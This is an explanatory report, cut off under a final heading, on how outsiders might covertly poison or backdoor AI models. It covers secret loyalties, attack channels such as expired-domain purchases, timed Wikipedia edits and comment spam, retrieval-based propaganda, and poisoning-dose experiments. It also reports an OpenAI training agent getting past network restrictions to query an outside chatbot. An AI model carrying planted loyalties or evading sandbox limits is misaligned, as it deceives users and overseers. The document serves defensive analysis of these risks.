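# Can outsiders covertly influence AI systems before any misalignment shows, and how to guard against it

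## What does influence without blatant misalignment mean?

Influence without blatant misalignment means that someone outside the developer changes what an AI model does while the model still appears normal. This could happen because developers train models largely on material that other people produced, such as web pages, public code, purchased examples and user ratings. An outsider could exploit that reliance or break into the systems that handle the material. Machine-learning researchers have studied parts of the problem, which they call backdoors, for about a decade. The worry that a widely used model might covertly work for a particular person or government is more recent.

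Suppose that many firms use the same coding agent, a language model that can write programs, edit files and run commands on its user's computer. It works well for all of them, except that when it comes across one particular company's files, it also runs a command that a stranger chose before the model existed. No other customer sees this happen, and the agent does well on the developer's tests, which contain no such files. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a small version of this agent by adding planted text to its training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a larger, hypothetical case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence gets a popular coding agent to add exploitable bugs only to software that looks American, and rarely enough that they pass for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

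Quanta Magazine (2025) describes alignment as the effort to bring AI models in line with human values and goals. By that standard, the coding agent is misaligned, at least towards one customer. Here, *blatant* misalignment means harmful or disobedient behaviour that ordinary use or standard safety tests would reveal, and the agent shows none. Whether misalignment is blatant therefore depends on the tests. A model that slants every political answer towards one government looks fine until somebody asks it a few hundred political questions and the slant becomes obvious. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne rank constant ideological bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model. A behaviour that stays dormant until the model sees a particular company's files is harder to detect, because the evaluator has to guess what to show the model.

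### How a model is made, and what comes in from outside

In conventional software, a programmer writes each instruction, so a reviewer can look for a line that somebody altered. A language model learns its behaviour from patterns in its training data, and that behaviour is encoded in the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers. A document planted in the training data therefore leaves no line of code for a security tool to flag.

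**Pretraining** is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web. Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for models that are tiny by commercial standards, and developers of leading models use trillions. Nobody can read that much, and anyone who can publish a web page can try to add to it. But they cannot control whether the page gets past the developer's filters, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it then has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

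**Post-training** turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It usually has several steps, and the pipeline that Hu and colleagues assembled is a fair example:

- In fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples of good answers and of correct tool use.
- In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred.
- In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

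Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining; one researcher told Quanta Magazine that the two are "many orders of magnitude apart". Developers also keep most fine-tuning data private, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally requires inside access. They allow for exceptions, because some post-training data is public and developers may train on user feedback. In the second case, outsiders could repeatedly coax a model into slanted answers and give those answers a thumbs-up.

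Outsiders have fewer ways to reach post-training, but how reassuring that is remains debatable. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international scientific report of that name, says that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, so this less accessible stage is becoming more important. However, small datasets can change a model's behaviour a lot. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, leads to broad bad behaviour. An outsider who managed to get examples into post-training might not need many.

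**Deployment** is when people use the finished model. The model reads their files, messages and web pages, but this does not normally change its weights. A web page with hidden instructions can hijack an agent for one session, but the next session starts from the same model. Deployment is also when a planted behaviour encounters the situation that triggers it. Ratings and conversations from deployment may be used in the next round of post-training.

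### Outsiders and insiders

An *outsider* is anyone without authorised control over how a model is trained. Outsiders include bloggers, users who rate answers, foreign intelligence services, and contractors who supply examples but do not decide how the developer uses them. An *insider* is an employee who abuses their access. Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as recruits of foreign services, ideologues, people with grievances, and especially executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business.

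The distinction between outsiders and insiders is not always clear in practice. Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, lists external actors, insiders, misaligned AI systems and combinations of these as possible attackers. A hacker who logs in with an engineer's stolen password is still an outsider on the definition above, because nobody authorised the access, but can do much of what the engineer could. If a state recruits the engineer, an outside actor is working through an insider.

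Whether an attacker is an insider or an outsider affects how far the existing evidence applies. Much of the writing on covertly loyal AI focuses mainly on the threat from insiders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that leaders within AI projects present the greatest risk, ahead of foreign adversaries. An experiment in which researchers freely edit the post-training data shows what an insider could do, and its results apply to outsiders only if they can access the same data.

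### Poisoning, backdoors and secret loyalties

*Data poisoning* means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It can produce a constant bias or a *backdoor*, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular *trigger* is present. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters or a whole situation, such as the presence of one company's files in the opening example. An intruder could also create a backdoor without poisoning, by training a doctored model elsewhere and replacing the real one with it.

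The term *principal* comes from agency law, where it means the party on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom the agent owes loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the agent may not exploit gaps in the principal's instructions to benefit a third party without the principal's consent. The literature on compromised models instead uses *principal* for that third party, meaning the person, company or state whose interests somebody has made the model serve while users think it is working for them.

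*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) centers on models with secret loyalties. Its companion post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, gives the fuller definition. A model has a *secret loyalty* when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and nobody discloses this to the operators, auditors, users or other people it affects.

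The intention condition rules out a model that comes to favour its maker because of a quirk of training. The non-disclosure condition rules out open favouritism, such as a directive in a published document on how the model should behave. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, because people can see them and object.

The coding agent in the opening example has a backdoor rather than a secret loyalty, according to the distinction in Kwon's earlier post, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. An attacker who installs a backdoor chooses in advance what the model will do when a trigger appears, whereas one who instils a secret loyalty chooses a goal and leaves the model to work out how to serve it. A secret loyalty therefore requires much more of the model, which has to represent who the principal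 is and what the principal wants, notice opportunities, and judge whether acting is worth the risk of exposure.

The later definition covers more cases. It ranks secret loyalties by how broad their triggers and actions are, and the narrowest closely resemble backdoors that happen to benefit someone. The forum post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* uses a stricter definition, counting a model as secretly loyal only if it pursues the principal's interests because they are the principal's. If the principal cares about animal welfare, a model that simply cares about animals too does not qualify, however useful the principal finds it.

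The wording affects how to weigh evidence. An experiment that plants a fixed response to a fixed trigger supports the claim that narrow secret loyalties are feasible. It is much weaker evidence about models that use their own judgement to pursue somebody's interests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone can build this broader kind with current methods.

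### Planted or accidental

Researchers have long worried that a model might acquire a hidden aim that nobody intended. Discussions often conflate this worry with the fear of sabotage. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes them by where the motive came from and what it is. The four invented examples below are modeled on the ones in that post.

| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other motive |
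|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | An employee tampers with post-training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist poisons pretraining data to instil an ideology |
| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward leaves the model loyal to the company's chief executive | The model picks up a drive for self-preservation during reinforcement learning |

Outsider influence belongs in the top row. The post's author expects most real cases to be either intentional loyalties or accidental motives of other kinds, and doubts that many people will try to plant an ideology, because few people are both committed to a deeply unpopular one and able to subvert a training pipeline. That reasoning seems right for tampering with a company's internal systems, but it is weaker for the public web, where trying is easy, though succeeding is much harder.

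The one prominent case from a deployed model probably falls in the bottom left. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that account is correct, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define it, because nobody intended the behaviour. In the forum post's terms it would be an accidental secret loyalty, which their definition rules out. The case shows what undisclosed deference to one person can look like in a product in use, but it is not evidence that anyone, let alone an outsider, has planted such deference.

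The origin of a motive matters, even when the resulting behaviour could be the same, mainly because the defences differ. An attacker has to get something into the training process, such as a document, a rating or an altered file. The developer controls access to that process and can block the attempt, or the attempt can leave traces in logs and datasets. Guarding access more closely doesn't help when a motive arises by accident, because no attacker has inserted anything.

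However, an attacker who knows which audits a developer runs can test the planted behaviour against them and adjust it until it passes, which an ordinary training process does not deliberately do. Attackers can also be deterred, though the threat of dismissal or prosecution presumably weighs more on a named employee than on an anonymous web author or a foreign agency.

The attacker also has the technical problem of giving the model the particular loyalty or behaviour they intended, and a near miss may be useless. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical attempt to make a model nudge conversations about Korea towards Pyongyang's view. The model might instead learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, and so expose the attempt. The post concedes that there is little evidence of this problem in practice, since the loyalties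 planted in two recent experiments did not spread beyond what was intended.

### Three questions to carry forward

"Can outsiders covertly influence AI systems?" is too coarse to answer with a yes or a no. It contains three questions:

1. **Entry.** Can an outsider get influence into the model at all?
2. **Ordinary use.** Once there, does the influence stay invisible to users and to standard tests?
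3. **Deliberate search.** Does it also stay hidden from people who suspect it and go looking?

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Poisoned web pages might give a model a political slant that evaluators spot within a day. Influence can also go unnoticed in ordinary use and still be found by a determined search. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites an auditing exercise in which the auditors identified a model's planted objective after they found the training data that had put it there. The success of a search depends heavily on what the searchers can access, and an outside auditor with only a chat window is in a much worse position than a developer with the full training record.

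The inference also fails in the other direction, which is easier to overlook. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into open models and found that audits limited to the models' inputs and outputs mostly failed to expose them. This is evidence about whether a deliberate search would find such a loyalty, but not about whether an outsider could introduce one, because the researchers did the training themselves. Hu and colleagues likewise assume that the planted documents reach the pretraining data, and measure only what happens afterwards.

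## Through which channels can outsiders reach a model, and have they been used?

An outsider might reach a model through at least eight channels, from a comment under a blog post to a break-in at the developer. They differ in how much access they require and, more importantly, in whether they can change the model's weights or only what it reads at deployment. Engineers call it *retrieval* when a finished model looks something up while answering. Press coverage of propaganda in chatbots often confuses training with retrieval, so each incident below needs three checks: whether it affected training or retrieval, whether anyone has shown that it was intentional, and whether an outsider was responsible.

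### Public web text

Outsiders can publish their own web pages and add comments, edits or code to many sites run by other people. They control the wording but very little of what happens afterward. A crawler, the program that collects pages for a dataset, has to fetch the page, the software that reduces it to plain text has to keep the relevant passage, and the passage then has to get through the developer's filters. Any effect on the model also has to last through post-training.

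Most research on poisoning used to assume that the attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this without much money.

One way to reach a model is to buy expired web domains that its training dataset links to. Because of storage costs and copyright, many datasets of captioned images contain only the captions and the images' web addresses, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one decides what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues calculated from the domains' prices that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets with roughly 400 million and 700 million images. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought a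 few of the domains, served no images and logged the requests. Across the ten datasets they studied, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether changing such a small share of the data could affect a model. On their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel the targeted image 60% of the time.

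The other way is to edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot is taken. Developers generally train on periodic snapshots of the site, so a malicious edit can remain permanently in a snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing history that a well-timed attacker could have got edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. Many smaller language editions were more exposed, with estimates as high as 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they concede that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

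It is less clear how far this applies to today's chatbots. The $60 figure applies to lists of image links. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many text datasets, stores the pages themselves, so buying a lapsed domain later doesn't change the archived copies. The maintainers of six datasets have since added integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had used the lapsed-domain attack and found none.

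Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed ordinary web text through the steps that come after publication. They considered an attacker who uses software to post comments on other people's websites, and broke the chance that a comment ends up in a training set into three parts:

*P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)*

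The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced real comments on archived pages with planted text, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still had one passed the filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%.

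Graf and colleagues compare the estimate of 0.13% of a web crawl with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%. The comparison favors the attacker because it assumes comments on every page in the crawl that accepts them. The first factor also counts pages that only display comments, and some of those sites will have spam filters, moderators or closed threads. However, an attacker can skip pages without comment sections, and the estimate for the remaining pages is about 4%. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could make the hundreds of thousands of attempts that a serious campaign might need. Nobody has tested this on the live web, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

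The same method showed that the text of online advertisements never enters Common Crawl's archive, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the tests, this rewriting removed crude planted strings but preserved about two-thirds of the planted opinions.

Text that reaches the training data may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data with planted comparisons between rival brands, such as claims that Boeing is better than Airbus. With one token in a thousand planted, their largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the planted brand in 71.5% of test comparisons after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples then cut the gap to under three percentage points, and larger models generally lost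 more of the effect than smaller ones. This is encouraging for mild biases, but it is weaker evidence about backdoors, which can be harder to train away and may need surprisingly few documents.

The work described so far consists of experiments and estimates. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for text that real opponents of AI had already placed where crawlers would collect it. Some of these opponents run tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. The developer of a service called Poison Fountain supplies plausible text and code containing deliberate errors, hoping to degrade models that train on it.

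Zhang and colleagues identified eight public sites that forum users had described as running such tools, then checked what Common Crawl had stored from them between January and June 2026. It had stored 564 distinct documents from three of the sites. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and nearly all the rest came from a tarpit called Nepenthes. One Nepenthes page, captured in early 2025, also appears in FineWeb, a public dataset used for pretraining.

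They then ran samples of the tools' output through public versions of the cleaning process, which test whether a document looks normal but not whether it is correct. Two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code they audited was faulty, yet 93.6% of the code passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Less of its prose passed, between 0.1% and 50.8% depending on the pipeline.

This is the clearest case of outsiders deliberately producing bad text for AI crawlers and getting some of it into training data. It is still far from a secret loyalty, because the people behind these tools openly say they want to disrupt AI training, and nobody has shown that any model behaves differently as a result. The effort also seems small. The tools' developers run all three sites that got through, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang and colleagues traced does not appear in Common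 Crawl. In the Reddit communities they studied that exist to oppose, defend or argue about AI, only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed involved data poisoning. This evidence doesn't cover commercial crawlers, because the companies that run them don't publish what they collect.

### Contractors, raters and other models

A contractor who writes example answers, or a vendor who sells datasets, controls complete training examples, including the answer that the model should imitate. The buyer already plans to train on these examples, so they don't depend on a web crawler finding them. They still have to pass the buyer's quality checks and make up enough of the final training data to affect the model, and their effect has to survive any later training. A contractor also takes more personal risk than a web author, because contracts, payments and account records link individuals to specific examples.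 A foreign intelligence service could recruit some contractors, but it might not control which tasks they receive.

There is little public evidence on this channel, but that shouldn't be very reassuring. Zhang and colleagues could search Common Crawl because anyone can download it. Outsiders can't search the examples that a developer buys privately, so a successful attack would probably become known only if the developer found it and chose to disclose it.

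Users who rate answers have less control. They choose what to ask and which answers to praise, but they cannot write the answers. For a coordinated campaign to work, the developer has to train on user ratings, and the campaign's ratings have to escape removal and carry enough weight against everyone else's. Ratings can only reinforce something the model already does at least occasionally, so a campaign could plausibly strengthen an existing slant. Getting a model to sabotage one company's code this way looks far harder, because the model would first have to produce the sabotage for someone to reward it.

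Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large one. An outsider could publish answers written by a model with an unwanted trait, or release the model itself. This would work only if a developer chose to use those answers or that model, and if the trait carried over to the new model.

Traits can pass from one model to another unintentionally, even when developers try to stop them. Owain Evans, who directs the AI research non-profit TruthfulAI, told 80,000 Hours that some of Google's Gemini models tended to deny that the year was 2026 and treat the date as science fiction or a hypothetical. He said Google DeepMind's alignment team found that one Gemini model could pass this habit to another through training data, even after the team had filtered out examples of it. No outsider was involved in this case. An outsider could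 exploit the same weakness only if the developer's model learned from a model the outsider had shaped, and leading developers can avoid much of that risk by using their own models as teachers.

### Reinforcement learning with web access

If a model practises tasks that require the web, its training includes live pages as well as material the developer collected beforehand. An outsider can change some of those pages between one attempt and the next.

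Planting a page does not let an outsider decide what the agent learns from it. Because this stage rewards results rather than imitation, the page must change the agent's actions, and those actions must score at least as well as the alternatives often enough for the agent to learn them. A page that is useful for the task may meet these conditions more easily than one that only carries propaganda, because an agent that relies on it will tend to succeed.

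A developer can try to close this channel by cutting the training environment off from the internet, but that can fail. In September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This counts as a training-side incident because outside text entered a run that could change a model's weights. The agent initiated the contact, so the incident is not evidence of an attack by the chatbot's operator, but it shows that an outside system can supply material to a training run without the developer having planned for it. OpenAI stopped the run, so whatever the agent picked up may never have reached a released model.

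### Pages and stored notes read at deployment

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. To influence those answers, an outsider needs to publish a page, get it into the search results and have the chatbot treat it as credible. This is much quicker than waiting for the next training run, and the outsider can revise the page at any time. But the influence is easier to spot and remove, because a chatbot that cites its sources shows where the claim came from, and the effect stops once the search tool no longer returns the page.

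Some assistants also store notes about a user and read them in later conversations. A web page or document might contain text designed to make the assistant save a false note, for instance that the user prefers a certain supplier. Companies have a motive to try this, since a stored preference could affect many later recommendations. It works only if the assistant mistakes the text for an instruction and the user overlooks the new note. A false note influences the assistant for longer than a search result does, but only in that user's account and only until it is deleted.

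The best-known case involving chatbots and web pages is the Pravda network, a collection of news-like sites that spread pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false stories. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in more than 33% of cases, and that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources. NewsGuard estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and said Western AI systems had been infected. The tactic is known as "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

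The citations are good evidence that the articles were retrieved, but they do not show that the articles changed any model's weights, as "grooming" and "infection" seem to imply. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, also warned that the network was likely to flood training data. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions again with web search switched off. If the false claims disappeared, retrieval would be the better explanation.

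In a later test, journalists at the German public broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots in 2026 and found the network cited as a source in only two cases (7%), according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The test also counted citations, whereas NewsGuard's headline figure counts repeated falsehoods, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk.

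At the other extreme, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 relevant answers from each model. GDI, an organisation that analyses online disinformation, chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search may return hardly anything except the propaganda. The 70% therefore describes the worst case and is a poor guide to what an ordinary user sees. The choice of topics may also explain why the estimates differ so much, since a chatbot has far more sources to draw on for a famous event than for an invented scandal that no newspaper debunked. If so, the number of Pravda articles matters less than the lack of better sources.

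A larger test also suggests that outsiders can reach models through retrieval. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit under EU sanctions that the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% explicitly rebutted them. Demos also describes how propagandists place false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots with web search will treat it as reliable.

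Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites between October and December 2025, according to an analysis reported in 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. These visits added little to the traffic of a large site such as RT, Russia's state broadcaster, but Claude alone supplied nearly a tenth of referrals to the Pravda network's own News Pravda site. The visits came from links that chatbots showed to users, so they again concern retrieval.

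The evidence that the Pravda network's operators intend to influence AI is indirect. NDR's data journalist Katharina Bews concluded from hundreds of thousands of the network's German articles that they are meant mainly for chatbots, and Centrum.cz reports that most of the network's articles have never had a human reader. The German edition has published more than 800,000 articles since June 2023, or roughly 700 a day, although the average had fallen to about 100 a day by June 2026. These facts are consistent with an attempt to reach AI systems, but also with a cheap automated operation whose funders judge it by how many articles it publishes.

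There is firmer evidence that a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, intended to influence chatbots, but the evidence doesn't show that it succeeded. The agency is a sanctioned Russian contractor that works on influence campaigns. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* relays Bloomberg's account of 73 leaked documents dated between May 2023 and April 2026. The documents include a proposal to create about 200,000 web pages for Germany and edit at least 100 items a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The word "train" is used loosely here, as Kateryna Sedova of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes the approach as an indirect one that floods search engines with pages that refer to one another. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites of the kind the agency had proposed, which their hosting company later blocked.

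Propaganda could still enter training data, with or without such a plan. Journalists say that the Pravda network also exploits Wikipedia, which developers do train on. State media publish enormous amounts of text, and a model may absorb some of it even if the writers had only human readers in mind. One possible sign of this is that a model answers the same question differently in different languages.

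24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that the Policy Genome initiative looked for such differences by asking six models about seven Russian disinformation narratives in Ukrainian, English and Russian. DeepSeek-V3, from China, gave only correct or partly correct answers in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed Russian propaganda in 29% of its Russian answers. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer 86% of the English questions and repeated Kremlin narratives in 86% of its Russian answers.

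These percentages are imprecise because each model gave only seven answers per language (126 in all), so DeepSeek's 29% is two answers. Russian-language training text might explain the results, but so might the developer's decisions in post-training. In one recorded case, Alice produced an accurate answer and then replaced it with a refusal, which looks like the effect of a filter that Yandex placed on top of the model. Yandex develops Alice, so such a filter would not count as outsider influence. The audit does not establish a cause or an intention for DeepSeek's answers.

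### Borrowed components and break-ins

Outsiders can also publish a doctored open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The publisher controls all of the model's training, so they can plant any behavior they are able to train. Lamerton and Roger's work on narrow loyalties showed that such models can look normal to audits that use only inputs and outputs. The publisher then needs people to use the model for something that matters. The doctored model would alter a leading developer's own model only if the developer used it to write, label or filter training data.

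Software is a less visible dependency. Developers build their training systems partly from programs that other people maintain, and a malicious update to one of them could change data or weights that pass through it. This dependency can be concentrated in a single program. In the logs that Carlini and colleagues kept, about 77% of the requests to their purchased domains carried the signature of one free download tool. Their proposed defences rely on the maintainers of such tools being honest. An attacker who compromised such a tool would need the bad version to spread before anyone noticed, and would still have to produce a useful change in the model.

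Breaking into the developer takes the most access. Depending on what intruders can reach, they might edit a dataset, the rules that assign rewards, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, or the files that hold its weights. They no longer have to hope that a crawler picks up their text, but they do have to make a change that staff don't notice. They also have to make it in a version that the company will release, because a developer is likely to have many versions of a model at any time, and tampering with an abandoned one achieves nothing.

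Outsiders therefore face a trade-off. Publishing text on the open web costs little and is mostly anonymous, but the author can barely tell whether it has had any effect. An intruder can see and control far more, but has to commit a serious crime against a company that has every reason to investigate. A well-funded intelligence service might accept that risk, or try several channels at once.

### What the known cases amount to

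Some of the most suggestive cases involve no outside attacker. Grok 4 tended to consult Elon Musk's views, which xAI says was unintended. Evans described another case, involving Claude, to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic keeps internal versions of its models that are supposed to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff can measure dangerous capabilities. These versions turned out to have some malicious tendencies. Evans thinks that training a model to help with many kinds of bad activities probably gave it a somewhat bad disposition in general. Anthropic had not intended this and did not release the models to the public, but its staff had been using them in development without knowing about these tendencies.

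Cases like these show that a model can acquire a bias or motive without its developer noticing, which makes it more plausible that a deliberately planted one could also go unnoticed. They provide no evidence that an outsider could plant one.

| Case | Training or retrieval? | Intent to influence AI? | Outsider responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI tools in web archives | Training data; no effect on a model shown | Yes, to disrupt | Yes |
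| Pravda network | Retrieval; effect on training not shown | Inferred, not proven | Yes |
| Social Design Agency plans | Neither shown | Yes, in leaked documents | Yes, for the plans |
| Foundation to Battle Injustice | Retrieval | Suspected | Yes, for the claims |
| DeepSeek's answers in Russian | Unknown | Not shown | Unknown |
| Alice's answers in Russian | Unknown; a filter in at least one case | Not shown | Not shown; Yandex is the developer |
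| OpenAI's September 2026 run | Training run | Not shown | No; the agent made contact |
| Gemini's denial of the date | Training | No | No |
| Anthropic's internal models | Training | No | No |
| Grok 4 and Musk's views | A disposition in the model, acting at deployment | No, according to xAI | No |

No row in the table shows an outsider deliberately changing a model's weights. No one has publicly confirmed that an outsider planted a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in use. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* argues that the threat is neglected, and a real example would have strengthened its case, but the only deployed system it offers is Grok 4.

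It is unclear how reassuring this is. Journalists can detect influence through retrieval because it leaves citations and web traffic. A successfully planted loyalty would leave neither, and developers, who are best placed to find one, publish little about their training data.

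## How much poisoned data does it take to plant a hidden behaviour?

In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, and larger models needed no more than smaller ones. Planting a backdoor that made an agent take a harmful action took far more, roughly half a million documents, and the backdoor worked about half the time on a single attempt.

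### Why larger training sets looked safer

Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others let the attacker control 0.1% of it. If success depends on the share, attacks get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model's weights). A model with 13 billion parameters would then need 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. For a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about six million documents.

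Larger models also learn more from each example, which might offset the poisoned data being a smaller share of a larger dataset. Scale therefore might not protect a model, but nobody had measured how the two effects balance when the dataset grows along with the model, as it does in practice.

### Gibberish from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. They trained four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and trained each version with three different random seeds.

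The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. It does little harm, but researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured until post-training has taught the model to refuse them. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 already means the text is visibly degraded.

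The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. Anthropic, an AI developer, ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In the charts it published, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. This suggests a threshold, which would explain why a total of 100 wasn't enough.

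The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model trained on with its standard dataset, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion the largest model trained on. The outcome was much the same for both models, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

To check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Training from scratch is expensive, so they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved point halfway through. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, although the model needed somewhat more of them when they were packed densely. The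 researchers suspect that success depends on how many weight updates include any poisoned examples.

Anthropic is fairly restrained about what this means for attackers. It argues that their main difficulty was always getting text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. That seems right for an attacker who has such a guarantee, but needing 250 documents rather than 155,000 makes a large difference to someone who posts text across the open web and hopes that some of it ends up in the training data.

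### Fine-tuning, and what clean training does afterwards

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

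The researchers fitted formulas to their results. In the fine-tuning formula, the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth. The pretraining formula didn't include dataset size. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit about as well.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but other factors can change it a lot. One is the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each example shifts the weights. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, adjusting it changed the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An outsider doesn't choose the learning rate and usually won't know it.

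Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When Pythia's pretraining continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language switch slowly became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

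Souly and colleagues also simulated alignment training by fine-tuning the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate on Pythia close to zero, and 100 such examples were enough to cut it to below 30% on GPT-3.5. However, the training targeted the behaviour they had planted. A developer who doesn't know what was planted has to hope that general post-training covers it. The researchers say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

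### A harmful action that survives post-training

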